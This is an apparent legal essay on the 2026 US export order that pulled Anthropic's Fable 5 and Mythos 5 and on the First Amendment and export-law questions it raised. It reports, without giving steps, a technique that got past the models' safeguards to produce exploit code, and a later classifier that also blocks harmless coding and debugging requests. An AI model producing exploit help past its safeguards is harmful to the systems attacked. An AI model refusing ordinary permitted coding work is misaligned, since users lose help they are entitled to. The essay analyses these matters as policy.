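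Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", and expressly included deemed exports, according to the text reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

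The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a second letter, and to those organizations' and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The arrangement resembled the access rule, except that the government chose the users and the list governed access to the whole model. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

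Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research.

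Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so a programmer fixing her own website may get a weaker answer than before. No statute required the new classifier, and Lutnick did not ask for it in his first letter, as published. But Anthropic added it while the licence requirement was keeping the model off the market. This is probably the closest the federal government has come to mandating refusals.

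### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past the safeguards, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

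Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws and none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and said all of them could produce the same demonstration. It said it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the technique had got past the filters only for requests of this kind.

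Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. The government published no comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department does these assessments. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

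The government's fear had some basis. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that someone will probably find a broad way around the safeguards eventually. An official might reasonably act before that happens. But the government won *Humanitarian Law Project* by relying on a finding by Congress and a sworn statement from an official, and a court would have wanted similar evidence here. If weaker models could do the same thing, removing Fable 5 alone would not have stopped anyone.

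### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The order could have exceeded the Commerce Department's powers even if the danger was real. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a company's servers and only the answer reaches Toronto. Whether Anthropic exports anything, and what, depends on how one describes that exchange.

| What the company might be exporting | Fit with export law | Effect on the First Amendment question |
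|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Few people receive them, and they may not be speech |
| Particular answers | Possible, if someone needs the answer to develop or use a controlled item | The government openly restricts information |
| Use of the running model | Doubtful | The restriction covers every answer, including harmless ones |

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most naturally to model weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the safeguards.

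The order instead covered use of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on that advice ever since, and it was still on the BIS website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

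Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that access to a model may amount to releasing it, because foreign laboratories might copy its abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. The bureau has also said that merely potential access to technology does not release it.

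Lutnick's stated legal grounds also had gaps. One was a regulation on military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his licence requirement also applied to a nurse in Norway. The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as that statute requires. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

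The government would have a stronger case under export law if it controlled particular answers, such as working attack code. But it would then be trying to keep information from people, which would make it much harder to argue that the restriction has nothing to do with speech. A court might avoid the constitutional question by reading the export law narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Edler*.

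### Whether Fable 5 was already "published"

Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published material, since almost anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible way to avoid the controls. But Fable 5 subscribers receive only answers, not the model itself, whereas subscribers to a scientific journal receive the journal. An answer that one user sees privately isn't published either, although the facts in it may be. Mythos 5 would not qualify on any reading of the exclusion, because Anthropic chose who could use it.

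A developer that posts its weights online for anyone to copy has a much better claim to the exclusion. Export law may therefore give the government more power over a model that its developer can monitor and withdraw than over one that nobody can withdraw. A government trying to stop models from giving dangerous help would normally want more power over the second kind.

### The rights of the people who lost access

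Foreign citizens abroad could not have challenged the order under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Congress had required groups that received federal money to fight AIDS overseas to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not impose that condition on the American groups, but in 2020 it ruled, by five votes to three, that the government could impose it on their foreign affiliates.

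Americans do have rights when they communicate with foreigners, however. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit struck down federal rules under which officials had denied American filmmakers certificates that helped them distribute documentaries abroad. The officials had judged some of the films propaganda. The court did not accept that the First Amendment protects Americans less when their audience is foreign. If Anthropic has speech rights in its models' answers, it could similarly argue that those rights are no weaker when the user is foreign.

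The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, such as students and engineers on temporary visas. *Bridges v. Wixon*, the case of the union leader the government tried to deport, supports their claim to First Amendment rights. A foreign doctoral student in Boston could have argued that the order denied her a research tool, and the information it could provide, because of her citizenship.

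The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The government could argue that the company chose to cut Americans off. But courts consider how people will foreseeably comply with a law, as one did in the Pennsylvania case on blocked websites. Lutnick's order took effect immediately, which gave Anthropic no time to build a more precise way to comply.

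That side effect could shrink. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information about users' citizenship. If the company could verify citizenship, a second order might not affect most Americans' access, and they would have weaker grounds to object. But they would still have to identify themselves before asking a question, much like the people in *Lamont* who had to request their mail.

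### How a court might have tested the order

Unlike the output ban, the order did not single out any subject. It stopped foreigners from asking Fable 5 about football as well as computer security. The government could therefore have called the order content-neutral and cited *TikTok* and *Karn*. But in *TikTok*, Congress was worried about data collection, while Lutnick was worried about what the models would do for hostile intelligence services. When a model helps those services by writing an answer, that worry is hard to separate from the answer's content.

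Whatever level of scrutiny applied, the order had the main features courts dislike in a prior restraint. Anthropic needed an official's permission before it could serve anyone covered by the order. Lutnick published no standard for granting permission, set no deadline for a decision, and did not have to prove his case in court. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter". Even a content-neutral permit system, like the one for Chicago's parks, needs clearer standards than the order provided.

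Anthropic said that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A company might also argue that officials restricted its product to punish it for its opinions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Pentagon in a separate suit over that dispute in August 2026. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her earlier comment that the government's position seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Hegseth's statement would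 be useful evidence of retaliation, but Lutnick issued the order, and Amazon's report gave him a reason unrelated to the company's views.

The order led to the models' removal, but it lasted only 18 days, and no court had time to rule on whether it was lawful. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Legion said it had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)).

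### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

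The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. That sentence doesn't remove officials' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on export law when it wrote to Anthropic.

In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next major model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

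Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It says the administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. It also warns that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, but gives no example of such a demand. Kessler's testimony supports the broader claim that the framework is voluntary only in name. Asked what would happen if the next company did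 not come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company or a journal to withhold something, as they did in the bird-flu dispute. But they violate the First Amendment if they suppress speech by threatening those who publish or distribute it.

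The leading case on official requests is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer also visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor returned the books to their publishers. The Supreme Court held that he had no real choice and that the commission was running an informal system of censorship.

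The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Vullo could punish real violations of insurance law, but she could not use that power to suppress the NRA's advocacy. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

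Those considerations conflict in the case of GPT-5.6. The published accounts describe a request, not a threat, and the White House offices that made it do not issue export licences. OpenAI also said it was cooperating voluntarily. But the same administration made the request within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. A company that refuses after Kessler's testimony would have a stronger claim than OpenAI had in June, because the head of the agency has now publicly mentioned the consequences.

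The official must also be trying to punish or suppress speech. A government could say that it only wanted time to test a powerful product, as it might ask a carmaker to delay a new car for brake tests. If a court accepted that explanation, the pressure might be unfair or unlawful for another reason without violating the First Amendment. A court would find the explanation harder to accept if officials asked a company to make its model stop answering questions on a particular subject.

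Lutnick's June 30 letter to Anthropic resembles *Vullo* more than the request to OpenAI does. Lutnick had the power to impose a licence requirement, had just used it, and said he might use it again if the company did not keep its commitments. If the new classifier blocked a programmer's harmless question, she could argue that the state had coerced Anthropic into refusing her. The government would reply that Anthropic improved its own safeguards and wanted to close the reported gap anyway.

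*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would be an obstacle to her claim. Two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court threw out the case 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had begun removing such posts before the officials contacted them, and the users could not show that government pressure had caused particular removals or would cause more.

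An AI user has better evidence on the first point, because OpenAI announced that it had limited the launch at the government's request, and Anthropic described its work with officials on the new classifier. She would have more trouble showing that the harm will continue. GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks, so a judge could no longer remedy that delay. The blocked coding questions are a more lasting harm, but Anthropic has its own reasons to keep the classifier, and a court order against the government would not require the company to remove it.
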